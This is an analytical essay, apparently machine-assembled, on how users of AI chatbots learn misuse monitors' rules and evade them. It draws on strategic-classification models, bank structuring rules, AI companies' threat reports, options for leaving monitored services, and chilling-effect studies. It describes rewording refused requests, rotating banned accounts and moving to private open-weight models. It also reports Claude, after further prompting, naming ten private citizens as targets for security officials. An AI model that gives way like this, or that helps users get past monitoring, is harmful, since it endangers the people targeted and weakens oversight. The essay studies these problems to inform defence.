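Therapists who turn away dangerous patients have a counterpart too, in AI companies that ban threatening users, as OpenAI did in June 2025.

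## How users learn a monitor's rules and stop triggering it

Someone OpenAI banned over violent messages can open another account and leave out whatever they think caused the ban. As more users do this, the monitor catches fewer of them.

### Where users find out

Companies publish some of their rules. OpenAI says it refers threats it considers credible and imminent, but it doesn't publish which scores or patterns its software uses. News of arrests reaches people who never read a policy, and it sometimes includes details about monitoring, such as the Florida investigators' statement that Anthropic's platform looks for key phrases.

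Users also learn from what happens to their own messages. ChatGPT refuses a request within seconds, so a user can reword it and try again. Trying again mostly teaches the user what the model will answer, which isn't the same as what the monitor flags. ChatGPT may answer the eleventh version of a request while OpenAI still has a record of the first ten. A warning reveals more about the monitor, especially if it comes right after the offending message. A ban may come after days of messages, and then the user has to guess which ones led to it.

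Some users study the safeguards systematically. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes rival AI developers that secretly collected Claude's reasoning to train their own models. One developer sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique, then built a larger campaign on the few that worked. An organisation that can automate its attempts can easily tolerate a failure rate that would discourage a person typing by hand.

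Some users study a platform's rules before breaking them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators, probably at a private Chinese technology company, who had analysed Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems and planned their fake accounts to survive enforcement. OpenAI found out because the operators used ChatGPT to polish their work reports about this.

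### Why some users learn more than others

A group that runs many accounts gets more feedback than a single user, and it can write down what it learns. According to Anthropic, a local state security bureau in China wrote up how it used Claude as a manual for the rest of the office. An Iranian opposition network kept shared files that included advice on avoiding detection, so its members didn't each have to learn from their own mistakes.

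AI can make this learning easier. A Russian espionage group in the same report had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Those agents were testing antivirus software, not an AI company's monitor, but the example shows that trial and error no longer takes much human effort.

A person in crisis, by contrast, has no colleagues to compare notes with. They may talk about violence for a few days, see no reaction and never wonder who else might read it. They may not learn that anyone was watching until they are banned.

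The users a monitor still catches are therefore increasingly the careless ones. Anthropic similarly considers open malicious intent in biological research a frequent sign that someone is not very sophisticated, because more capable people can make their requests look legitimate. In another of its cases, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the purpose was harder to see.

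Careless people can still be very dangerous, as the Tumbler Ridge case showed.

### A game between the monitor and its users

Computer scientists study this problem under the name *strategic classification*. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe it as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury first publishes a rule, f, that accepts or rejects people according to their features. A Contestant whose true features are x can then present different features, y, at a cost of c(x, y). The Contestant chooses the y that maximises

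f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The Jury knows that Contestants will do this, and it looks for the rule whose verdict on y most often matches the correct verdict on x. For a misuse monitor, acceptance means that the user avoids a flag.

As an invented example, suppose a monitor gives users scores from 0 to 99 and flags everyone at 70 or above. Users can lower their scores by up to 20 points through disguise, but going further would take more effort than avoiding a flag is worth. The service has 300 dangerous users, ten at each score from 70 to 99. Before they learn the rule, the monitor flags all 300. Once they learn it, the 200 with true scores of 70 to 89 bring their scores below 70, and the monitor flags only the 100 with true scores of 90 or above.

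The company can respond by moving the line to 50. A dangerous user with a true score of 70 can get down only to 50, so the monitor catches all 300 again. It also flags every harmless user between 50 and 69 who has not adapted, which adds to the false alarms. These users have nothing to hide and no reason to think about the line, but they are flagged because other people disguised their messages. If they disguised theirs too, they would all drop below 50 and the new line would work as well as the old one did originally.

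Now suppose that the line is still at 70 but only half of the dangerous users at each score learn the rule. The 100 informed users who score between 70 and 89 escape, and the monitor catches the other 200, of whom 150 never learned the rule. Uninformed users make up half of the dangerous users but three quarters of those caught. A company that studied only the users it caught would conclude that dangerous users are more careless than they are.

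Moving the line also works only while users can lower their scores by no more than 20 points. If practice raises that limit to 30, users with true scores of 70 to 79 can also get below the new line. The limit depends partly on what follows a flag, because people will go to more trouble to avoid a police visit than a warning. A company's scores may therefore become less informative once it starts reporting users.

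Hardt and colleagues proved that when the difficulty of disguise can follow any pattern, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), which treats the game as part of a wider class of problems where a prediction changes what it predicts, also calls finding the best rule intractable. These results concern the hardest cases, and a company could still find a decent rule for its own service. A bigger practical obstacle is that an AI company has to guess how hard disguise is for each user, whereas the Jury in the game knows this for each Contestant.

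### When it helps to rely less on a score

A company can give less weight to information that users can easily change, instead of moving the line. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies when this improves decisions. The more weight a decision-maker puts on a piece of data, the more people gain by manipulating it, and the less it reveals about them.

A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let η be how dangerous a user is and γ how strongly they respond to monitoring by disguising their messages, both measured as differences from the average. The company sees a score, x, and estimates the user's danger as βx, where β is the weight it gives the score. Disguise increases with that weight:

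x = η − βγ

The error in the company's estimate is βx − η, which equals −(1 − β)η − β²γ. If η and γ are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error is

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from giving the score too little weight, and the second is the error from disguise, which grows quickly as the weight rises.

| How the company uses the score | Weight (β) | Average squared error |
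|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 0 | 1.00 |
| Chooses the best weight in advance and keeps to it | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Keeps adjusting the weight to fit recent data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Takes it at face value | 1 | 1.00 |

In this example, taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. A company that repeatedly refits the weight to its latest data ends up at 0.68, where refitting no longer changes it. It would do better at 0.59, but staying there would mean not refitting, because when users respond to a weight of 0.59, their scores look reliable enough to justify 0.74. If the company then raised the weight to that level, users would disguise more and the error would rise to about 0.37.

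Frankel and Kartik's main result is that the best policy a decision-maker can commit to in advance gives the data less weight than would seem right afterwards. In this example, commitment reduces error modestly, by about 9 per cent compared with constant adjustment. Most of the improvement comes from not taking the score at face value.

The argument depends on people responding to the weight, and on some responding more than others. If everyone lowered their score by the same amount, the company could correct for it, as moving the line to 50 corrected for 20 points of disguise. If a lonely teenager doesn't know the monitor exists, discounting what he writes only loses information. The result therefore applies better to organised scammers than to people in crisis.

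An AI company would also find it hard to keep such a commitment. The model treats overestimating and underestimating danger as equally bad, but missing an attacker is far worse than investigating a novelist. After a shooting, few people would accept that a company had given an alarming message little weight so that other users would keep talking. Competition makes commitment harder still. In Frankel and Kartik's example of banks that use credit data, one bank among many has little reason to give that data less weight, because its own policy barely affects how borrowers behave. AI companies may be in the same position if users assume they all monitor the same way.

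### Cash deposits just below the line

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. The threshold is public and has not changed since the Treasury set it in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. A customer who wants to avoid a report can split a large deposit into smaller ones. Splitting deposits for this purpose is a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal.

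Bank reporting rules anticipate the simplest way to avoid a cash report, which is to split a large deposit into smaller ones on the same day. Banks must add together one person's cash transactions for the day, as a Treasury inspector's report reproduced by Tax Notes explains. They must also file a separate report on suspicious transactions, generally from $5,000 upwards. Someone who keeps depositing slightly less than $10,000 may therefore avoid a cash report but prompt a suspicious transaction report. Attempts to stay below the threshold then become a signal, although a shopkeeper who happens to take in $9,500 a week can produce the same pattern.

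It is much harder to establish how common splitting is. GAO's figures count the reports that banks filed, so they leave out cash that people kept below the threshold. An unusual number of deposits just under $10,000 would be good evidence of splitting, but finding it requires banks' records of transactions they did not have to report. Even then, investigators could not tell from the cluster alone whether the cash was drug money or lawful savings whose owner wanted to avoid paperwork. The banking precedent therefore shows that regulators take adaptation seriously, but not how many people adapt.

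The effect of changing the reporting thresholds is easier to estimate. In 2020 GAO reported a Treasury analysis which found that if both thresholds had been twice as high in 2018, banks would have filed 65 per cent fewer cash reports and 21 per cent fewer suspicious activity reports. Nearly two thirds of the cash reports must therefore have been for amounts between $10,000 and $20,000. Police agencies feared that such a change would harm their investigations.

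In practice, inflation has lowered the cash-reporting threshold in real terms. GAO notes that the Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold, which would be about $75,000 in 2024 prices. The number of cash reports has risen by about 62 per cent since the 2002 fiscal year, which GAO suspects is partly because of inflation. Police used only a small portion of the reports in the period GAO reviewed, and GAO recommended reducing the number of unused reports. Lowering the monitor's threshold from 70 to 50 similarly brings in many more ordinary people.

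Bank customers know the exact reporting threshold and how close they are to it. Chatbot users can't see either, which should make it harder for them to adapt precisely. But a chatbot user can leave the most revealing part of a plan out of the conversation, while someone with $50,000 in cash still has to put all of it somewhere.

### What AI companies have seen users change

OpenAI and Anthropic publish regular threat reports about people they have banned, mostly scammers, hackers and operators of covert propaganda. OpenAI writes in the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that large scam centres very often try to restart after a disruption and change part of their behaviour, probably to avoid detection. One scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text after people online began treating them as a sign of AI writing. The scammers probably meant this to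 fool victims and social networks, not OpenAI's monitor, but it suggests that they followed public discussion about detection.

OpenAI exposed a Russian propaganda operation called "Stop News" in October 2024. The operators had been unusually heavy users of ChatGPT's image generator, but when they later returned, they asked mostly for text, including scripts for short videos. The French agency that tracks foreign propaganda also noticed a steep drop in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published their findings. The timing suggests that the operators read those findings, though they may simply have decided that video would attract more viewers.

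Banned users can return quickly. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virus researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. The operator regained access within days and was using new identities within weeks. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to a second group of accounts. A propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts.

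Some users adapted within a conversation instead. When Claude refused parts of a project to manipulate Malaysian politics, the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building toward the same goal. In another case, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials on suppressing unrest, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets.

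Refusing to help with a plan may not stop it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

### How investigators found them again

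OpenAI recognised Stop News partly because its operators were still writing for the same fake news websites. They could easily stop making images, but abandoning the websites would have meant starting again. Changing behaviour to avoid detection is most useful to people who can drop what exposed them and still achieve their aim.

Running many accounts can also expose an operation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* gives an example from distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The example request looks like ordinary data analysis on its own, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal the distillation. Anthropic also uses patterns of behaviour to look for people it has banned, including the Bangladeshi propagandist, whom it expects to try again.

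AI companies also find misuse through each other's investigations. An influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 was connected to one that OpenAI had banned the year before. In 2026 OpenAI told Anthropic about banned users who had returned to ChatGPT, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan account producing fake grassroots posts on Claude. This was one of two influence operations, out of nine in Anthropic's September report, that came to light through outside tips. The other tip came from a group that investigates Russian propaganda. So at least some operations had escaped Anthropic's own detection until someone else pointed them out.

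Often the users told the chatbot what they were doing. Three Iranian propaganda operations hid their location when they signed up for Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversation. Some scam workers in Cambodia gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked ChatGPT for tax advice. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators told ChatGPT, in Russian, to remove any sign that a Russian had written their posts. Those posts led investigators to a fake research institute with a much larger propaganda effort around it.

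These people were much more careful about what outsiders would see than about what they told the chatbot. It may not have occurred to them that the chatbot could report them, or they may have accepted the risk because a chatbot gives better help when it knows the context.

Companies learn from these cases too. OpenAI wrote in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* that every operation it disrupts helps it improve its defences. Anthropic updated its detection software after studying 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. A monitor therefore doesn't have to get steadily worse as users learn its rules. Which side learns faster is unknown, because neither company publishes how many banned users return or how many of those it catches.

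The threat reports can't supply that figure because they cover only people who were caught. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are notable ones, not typical misuse, and it chose the 832 accounts because it had enough detail to analyse them. The reports omit anyone who disguised their activity perfectly and anyone who gave up after a first ban, so they may understate both how well disguise works and how often bans succeed.

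They are also a poor guide to lone attackers. Propagandists have to publish, scammers have to contact victims, and developers copying a model need enormous numbers of answers, so investigators have activity they can recognise. A person planning violence alone may need only an occasional conversation and a new email address.

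## Where AI users can go when they leave a monitored service

People who leave a monitored chatbot, or are banned from it, have several places to go, which differ in cost and in who can still read the conversation.

| Destination | Money | Skill | Model quality | Who can read the chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account, same service | None | Little, unless there is an identity check | Same | The same company |
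| Rival service | Often free | None | Similar or lower | The rival |
| Small companion app | Free to about $25 a month | None | Varies | The developer |
| Resold access | Unclear | Finding a reseller | Same, if the reseller is honest | The reseller and the AI company |
| Open-weight model on someone else's servers | Cents to dollars per task | Some | Months behind the best | Possibly the host |
| Open-weight model at home | A powerful computer | More | Up to a year behind | Nobody else |

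### Another account or another company

Opening a new account takes little effort where the company asks only for an email address and a date of birth. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes how easily young people could sign up to Character.AI, a service where users chat with invented characters, by giving a false age.

The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, but nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or AI companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Some of those children probably used a parent's account, so the survey doesn't show how many lied about their age.

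The company can still see a user who opens a new account, but it may not recognize them, as with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. The user mainly loses their history. In November 2026, some people who said OpenAI had closed their accounts reported losing saved chats and memories, though EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes these reports as unverified.

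Identity checks make a new account harder to open, but they also drive away people with no known plan to hide. One user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers and companion chatbots, feared being hacked or identified and left a platform that asked to verify their face. In *There is minimal downside to switching to open models*, Marble (2026) gave Claude's new identity checks as the reason for moving to other models.

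Many people already have a second chatbot. EMARKETER's *Inside the genAI traffic pattern that’s causing ChatGPT to lose out* reports that 6.4 per cent of people with the ChatGPT app also have Claude on their phones.

Organised groups often use several models at once. In the cases OpenAI disclosed in October 2025, they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). One cluster of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine a system for automated phishing (sending fraudulent messages) that they wanted to run on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Even if a rival company monitors its users well, it sees only the part of the plan that involves its own model. It also doesn't know that another company has banned a user unless the companies share information.

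### Small apps with few rules

Character.AI had about 184 million website visits a month when it began barring under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*. Teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, where small developers went to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed four of these developers for *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (2026). One, Dennis Colley, said people were leaving Character.AI and added, "I'm totally trying to capitalise on it".

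Another developer, Minh Luong, said he gained the first 10,000 users of his platform, OpenCharacter, by commenting on Reddit and paying a few TikTok influencers. He said it now has 100,000 users. OpenCharacter let people connect their own models, including open-weight ones that had no safety guardrails and would "pretty much say anything". A much smaller site, Seewa AI, had nearly 400 users. It allowed ten free messages a day and charged $12.49 or $24.99 a month for more.

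These apps are often less private than they look. Seewa told users that it encrypted all conversations, but its developer, Noé Campo, could read every one and see the photos people uploaded. Luong had also read many users' chats and found them "quite disturbing". Someone who leaves ChatGPT to avoid its reviewers may therefore move to an app whose developer can read everything he writes.

A developer working alone is a poor substitute for a misuse monitor. They may notice a threat, but are unlikely to have trained investigators or a procedure for contacting the police. Rudolf Fancsiki, who runs a role-play app in Romania, reviews flagged content with his wife. He told the Bureau that stronger age checks would only drive users away, which gives developers of small apps a commercial reason to know little about their users.

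The Bureau's "banned users" are mostly teenagers whom Character.AI excluded because of their age. Their experience shows that people can easily find another service, but it is weak evidence of how someone planning violence would behave. *Technically Love* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about romance with AI, found that users also commonly asked for or recommended platforms with looser moderation after services tightened their rules on sexual, violent or emotionally intense role-play.

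Some people stop rather than move to another service. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes a user who had spent over ten hours a day on Character.AI and found it less enjoyable after it banned violent content. A stricter rule may reduce such users' activity as well as the company's ability to see it.

### Resold access

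In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in cyberattacks using AI since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software send requests to a model. A reseller obtains access to one and passes on its customers' requests.

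The AI company still receives those requests and can scan them, but it may see only the reseller's account. If many customers share that account, their histories are mixed, and banning it cuts off all of them without identifying any. The reseller can also read the requests and may know who paid for them.

Resold access makes most sense for someone who needs a leading model but can't keep an account, like the researchers in unsupported countries who used the hidden Claude platform that Anthropic banned in May. A person who only wants to talk about an attack has easier options. The NCSC doesn't show how many attackers had left a monitored service, and some may never have used one.

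### Running a model privately

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that people who run an open-weight model privately avoid monitoring and can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. AISI didn't need to undo that training in its tests, because when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, asking again a few times was enough to get it to comply.

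The strongest open-weight models, however, are too large for an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz. Parameters are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's would take up 1.4 terabytes. A high-end gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take more than 40 cards.

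Most people who want a model that size must therefore use someone else's computers. Marble considers the companies that host open models "dodgier" on privacy than Anthropic or OpenAI, and says that running a model yourself has at least two of three drawbacks: expense, complexity and slowness.

Smaller models fit on a home computer, but they are weaker. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models' performance within a year. Someone who wants complete privacy may therefore have to accept a model about a year behind the best, while someone willing to trust a host can use one much closer to the best.

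### The capability gap as the price of leaving

A simple rule describes the choice for someone who fears the monitor. They leave if

p × C > G + S

Here p is the user's estimate of the chance of getting caught, and C is how bad that would be for them. G is how much worse the alternative is for their purpose, and S is the other drawbacks of switching, such as expense, effort and lost history. More police referrals raise the left side, and better open-weight models lower G. A ban lowers S because the user has already lost their history.

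Researchers usually measure the gap behind G by how long ago the best closed models performed as well as the best open-weight models do now.

| Source and date | Ability tested | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
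| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The gap is small but not steadily shrinking. AISI found that it had narrowed for hacking, while Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that it had widened slightly for general ability. Epoch's October figure for hacking comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap AISI measured has widened again.

Epoch AI compares the four-month general delay, which corresponds to 8 points on its capability index, to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faults at the companies hosting open models may exaggerate it in private tests.

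New closed models can also suddenly widen the gap between closed and open-weight models. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI had warned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would match the big advances closed models made that spring.

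Users rarely have a financial reason to stay on a monitored service. AISI's largest simulated attacks used up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. A run of that length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 or $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. In the same comparison between Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost $0.28. But developers charge these prices for running the models on their own servers, where the user's requests are not private. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home pays mainly for the computer.

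A shorter delay makes leaving easier because new abilities are exclusive to monitored services for less time. If a closed model can first carry out a certain kind of attack in January, open-weight models can do the same in August with a seven-month delay, or in May with a four-month delay. Even if the delay stays the same, leaving gets easier over time because open-weight models keep improving and most tasks don't get harder.

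In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's models so profitable. A hacker who needs only that level of ability loses little by leaving a monitored service, even if a better model exists.

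Not all serious hackers have left, though. Among the hackers in a study by Anthropic, the share it rated medium or high risk rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the study period to 56 per cent in the second. Better models may attract serious hackers faster than monitoring drives them away. The increase could also reflect better detection, or less skilled hackers moving elsewhere, which could raise the share even if the number of serious hackers fell.

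The capability gap matters least for someone brooding over an attack. They may want a chatbot to agree with them or help write a violent fantasy, and almost any chatbot can do that. Even a year-old model on a home computer would be good enough, so G is close to zero. If they stay on ChatGPT, the reason is more likely to be habit, convenience, or attachment to a chatbot that remembers them. Monitored services are therefore better able to keep people with difficult technical tasks than the lone attackers whom police referrals are mostly meant to stop.

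### How many users move

There seems to be no published count of how many AI users move to another service after a ban or a change in monitoring. The available figures cover switching for any reason. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of visits to generative AI websites fell from about 76 per cent in June 2025 to 53 per cent in May 2026, while Gemini's rose from under 9 to around 27 per cent. People had many reasons to try Gemini, and because total use was growing, ChatGPT's share could fall without anyone leaving it.

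Reports of growing interest in open models have the same limitation. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) attributes some of businesses' interest to American limits on access to the most advanced models. A company that worries about losing its supplier has a very different reason to switch than a user who fears the police.

Character.AI's ban on under-18s would have been a good opportunity to measure displacement, because it began at a known time and affected a known group. A panel like the one that recorded where Parler's users went could have tracked the banned users to other websites and apps. It would still have missed anyone who switched to a model running on their own computer.

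### Signals outside the chat

Moving to another AI service hides only the conversation. The rest of a plan can still leave traces:

- Purchases. A shop or bank may notice someone buying weapons, ammunition or chemicals, although most such purchases are lawful and ordinary on their own.
- Travel. Tickets, phone location records and cameras can show visits to a target, but usually nobody looks at them until there is a suspect.
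- Posts and remarks elsewhere. Attackers sometimes tell others about an attack beforehand, which researchers call *leakage*.
- Worried relatives and friends. They may see a weapon or a change in behaviour, and can call the police without knowing anything about the person's chats.
- Hosting records. A company that rents out servers for running a model may have the customer's name, payment details and connection times, even if it never looks at the conversations.

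The people around someone who makes a threat often already know about it. Most of the intended victims whom the trainee psychiatrists in San Francisco reached already knew. But those threats came from people in treatment, and someone who lives alone and confides only in a chatbot may give others much less warning.

Signs of a cyberattack can appear on the victim's own network. The NCSC said the AI hacking software it had seen was "noisy" and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future versions might be stealthier.

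Covert propaganda has to appear in public, which helped investigators trace a campaign against Japan's prime minister that ChatGPT had refused to help a user plan. The user later brought ChatGPT progress reports that described operators using the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers. OpenAI searched for a hashtag mentioned in one report and found it on X, Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes that its models had apparently not made.

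That investigation depended on the user coming back. A related YouTube video had only four views, so few people would have noticed it without knowing what to look for. The posts were still available after the user moved to other models, but investigators had learned from the chat which posts mattered.

The same problem affects most of the other signals. A rifle purchase or a visit to a school means little until someone has a reason to connect it with a plan, and a server company usually has no reason to examine a customer until the police ask. If the user runs the model at home, their disk may hold a complete record of the conversations, but the police can read it only after they have identified the person and seized the computer.

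## How far knowing about monitoring changes what people type

People who hear that somebody may read their messages can stay on the same service and change only what they type. The best measurements of this predate chatbots. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency, where he was a contractor. They revealed mass internet surveillance. Wikipedia and Google worked as before, but millions of their users had just learned that the government might see what they looked up.

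### Reading about terrorism after the Snowden leaks

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) tested whether people then read less about terrorism. He found 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched a list of terrorism-related words, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", which analysts at the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The list was a convenient way to pick topics that might make readers nervous, and he didn't assume that they knew about it.

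Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell from about 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards, or 19 per cent. A comparison of averages can't distinguish a sudden fall from a slow decline, so Penney also fitted a model to the monthly figures from January 2012 to August 2014:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the leaks

Here *after* is 0 before the leaks and 1 from then on. The existing monthly trend is b, the sudden change is c, and any change in the trend is d. A chilling effect should make c negative, and a negative d would mean the effect grew over time.

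| Articles | Sudden fall in monthly views | Fall relative to May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | 995,085 | 34% |
| The same without "Hamas" | 693,617 | 24% |
| The 30 most privacy-sensitive | 225,867 | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security (comparison) | 90,921 | 19%, not significant |

The article on Hamas distorts the first row because its traffic shot up during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Leaving it out is sensible, but Penney's suggestion of a long-term and possibly permanent chill depends on that choice. Views dropped and then started growing again if the article is included, but if it is left out, they went from growing by about 41,000 a month to shrinking by about 26,000. His data also stop 14 months after the leaks. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) adds that a study of English Wikipedia may not apply to other languages.

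The leaks also had a smaller effect than it appears from the table. English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15 per cent of its views in June 2013, so Penney attributes only the remaining 10 points or so of the terrorism articles' fall to fear of surveillance. Comparison with articles on subjects such as government security agencies gives a similar but very uncertain figure. Penney emphasises that these articles lost far fewer views than the terrorism articles, but they had little more than half as many to begin with. Their views fell by 19 per cent and those of the terrorism articles by 26, a gap of 7 points. When he corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the falls were 7 and 25 per cent, a gap of 18 points.

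The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 probably drew extra readers to articles about terrorism just before the leaks, which would make the later fall look larger than it was.

Even so, some readers probably did avoid these topics. Penney can't tell who they were, because Wikipedia's figures count only page views. Nearly all of these readers must have been students, news readers and others with no plan to hurt anyone.

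### Google searches

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied the same event using Google Trends, which tracks the popularity of search terms over time. They collected data on 282 terms in 11 countries and had people rate each term's sensitivity. After the leaks, users searched less for terms that the raters thought could get someone into trouble with the American government. Penney puts the fall at about 5 per cent. In the United States, searches fell mainly for these terms, while in other countries people also searched less for personally sensitive ones.

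In a note that the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (2014), Tucker listed several reasons to expect no change, including that the leaks might not interest many people.

Unlike Wikipedia's view counts, Google Trends measures a term's popularity relative to other searches, so the figure can fall because people are searching more for something else. In the Trends data, users who switched to another search engine would also look as if they had stopped asking. Both studies depend on the same month, so anything else that happened in June 2013 could have affected both.

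If chatbot users reacted on a similar scale, and only the harmless ones did, the monitor would work about as well as before. In the earlier invented example with 10,500 flagged users, precision would rise from 4.8 to 5.3 per cent if a tenth of the harmless ones stopped writing anything alarming. The harm would fall on the people who no longer felt free to ask a lawful question.

Dangerous users have more to lose and may react more strongly to monitoring, but the Snowden studies can't separate them from everyone else. Those studies also measured searches and page views, which reveal little about why somebody wants the information, whereas chatbot users often explain why. An overseer could therefore lose more useful information when one candid conversation doesn't happen than when many searches don't.

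People may also react more strongly to arrests than to news of surveillance. After Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, the government arrested thousands of people, many after investigating what they had posted online. *Self-Censorship Under Law* (2022), a study of Hong Kong's national security law, describes research by Tanash and colleagues that measured how Turkish users' behaviour on Twitter changed afterwards. Those users faced a government that punished political opinions with little due process, so they probably reacted more strongly than people would to a few police visits over violent threats.

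The Hong Kong study defines self-censorship as withholding or falsifying what one says for fear of the consequences, which covers both silence and disguise. Counts of searches or page views can reveal silence, but they would miss someone who carried on under a false pretext.

### What chatbot users say they would do

There is much less research on chatbots. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), participants used a chatbot with a privacy panel for tasks that involved censoring personal information. At least seven said the experience had made them think more about privacy and take more care over what they submitted. One, who had used ChatGPT to write emails and summarise documents, now thought before sending a prompt and was "removing or faking such data" where possible.

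An overseer would see that as disguise, although this user had an innocent reason. If many people start giving chatbots false details, those details become a weaker sign that someone has something to hide.

These are people's own accounts, given to researchers who had just drawn their attention to privacy. The participants may have exaggerated, or been sincere but soon returned to their old habits. They were also protecting personal data, which a user can often leave out and still get the same answer, whereas leaving out an emotion or a plan changes the conversation.

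Nobody seems to have published an experiment that answers the question directly. In such an experiment, researchers would tell randomly chosen users that staff may read their messages and report threats to the police, then compare what they typed with what other users typed. The closest evidence is still that patients stayed silent when their therapists had to report them, but most of those patients were not talking to a machine they could use anonymously at any hour.

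What people say about surveillance is a poor substitute for such an experiment. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, whom Penney quotes, pointed out that anyone can claim that surveillance has silenced them, but it is often impossible to prove what they would otherwise have said. The available comparisons show that people's stated attitudes can overstate or understate changes in their behaviour. Among German internet users, mistrust of how governments and companies handle data rose by nine percentage points between 2011 and 2013, but only a minority said they had changed how they managed their data.

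Penney's study has an example of the reverse. Traffic to articles on 48 topics fell, although the people he surveyed leaned slightly towards not avoiding those topics. He asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online, on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average was 2.62, which is below the midpoint of 3, though Penney reads it as a sign that people would avoid the topics.

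People posted angrily in August 2025 when OpenAI disclosed that it might report users, but their posts don't show that anyone closed an account or typed anything different. One of the critics Al-Sibai quoted, the public defender Stephen Hardwick, worried about lawyers who have to write about crimes for work. His concern is reasonable, since a defence lawyer's notes can look a lot like a confession.

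### Why attackers tell people beforehand

Many people who commit serious violence tell somebody first, even though staying silent would be safer for them. This leakage includes boasts, hints, threats, diary entries and online posts, whether or not the person meant anyone to act on them.

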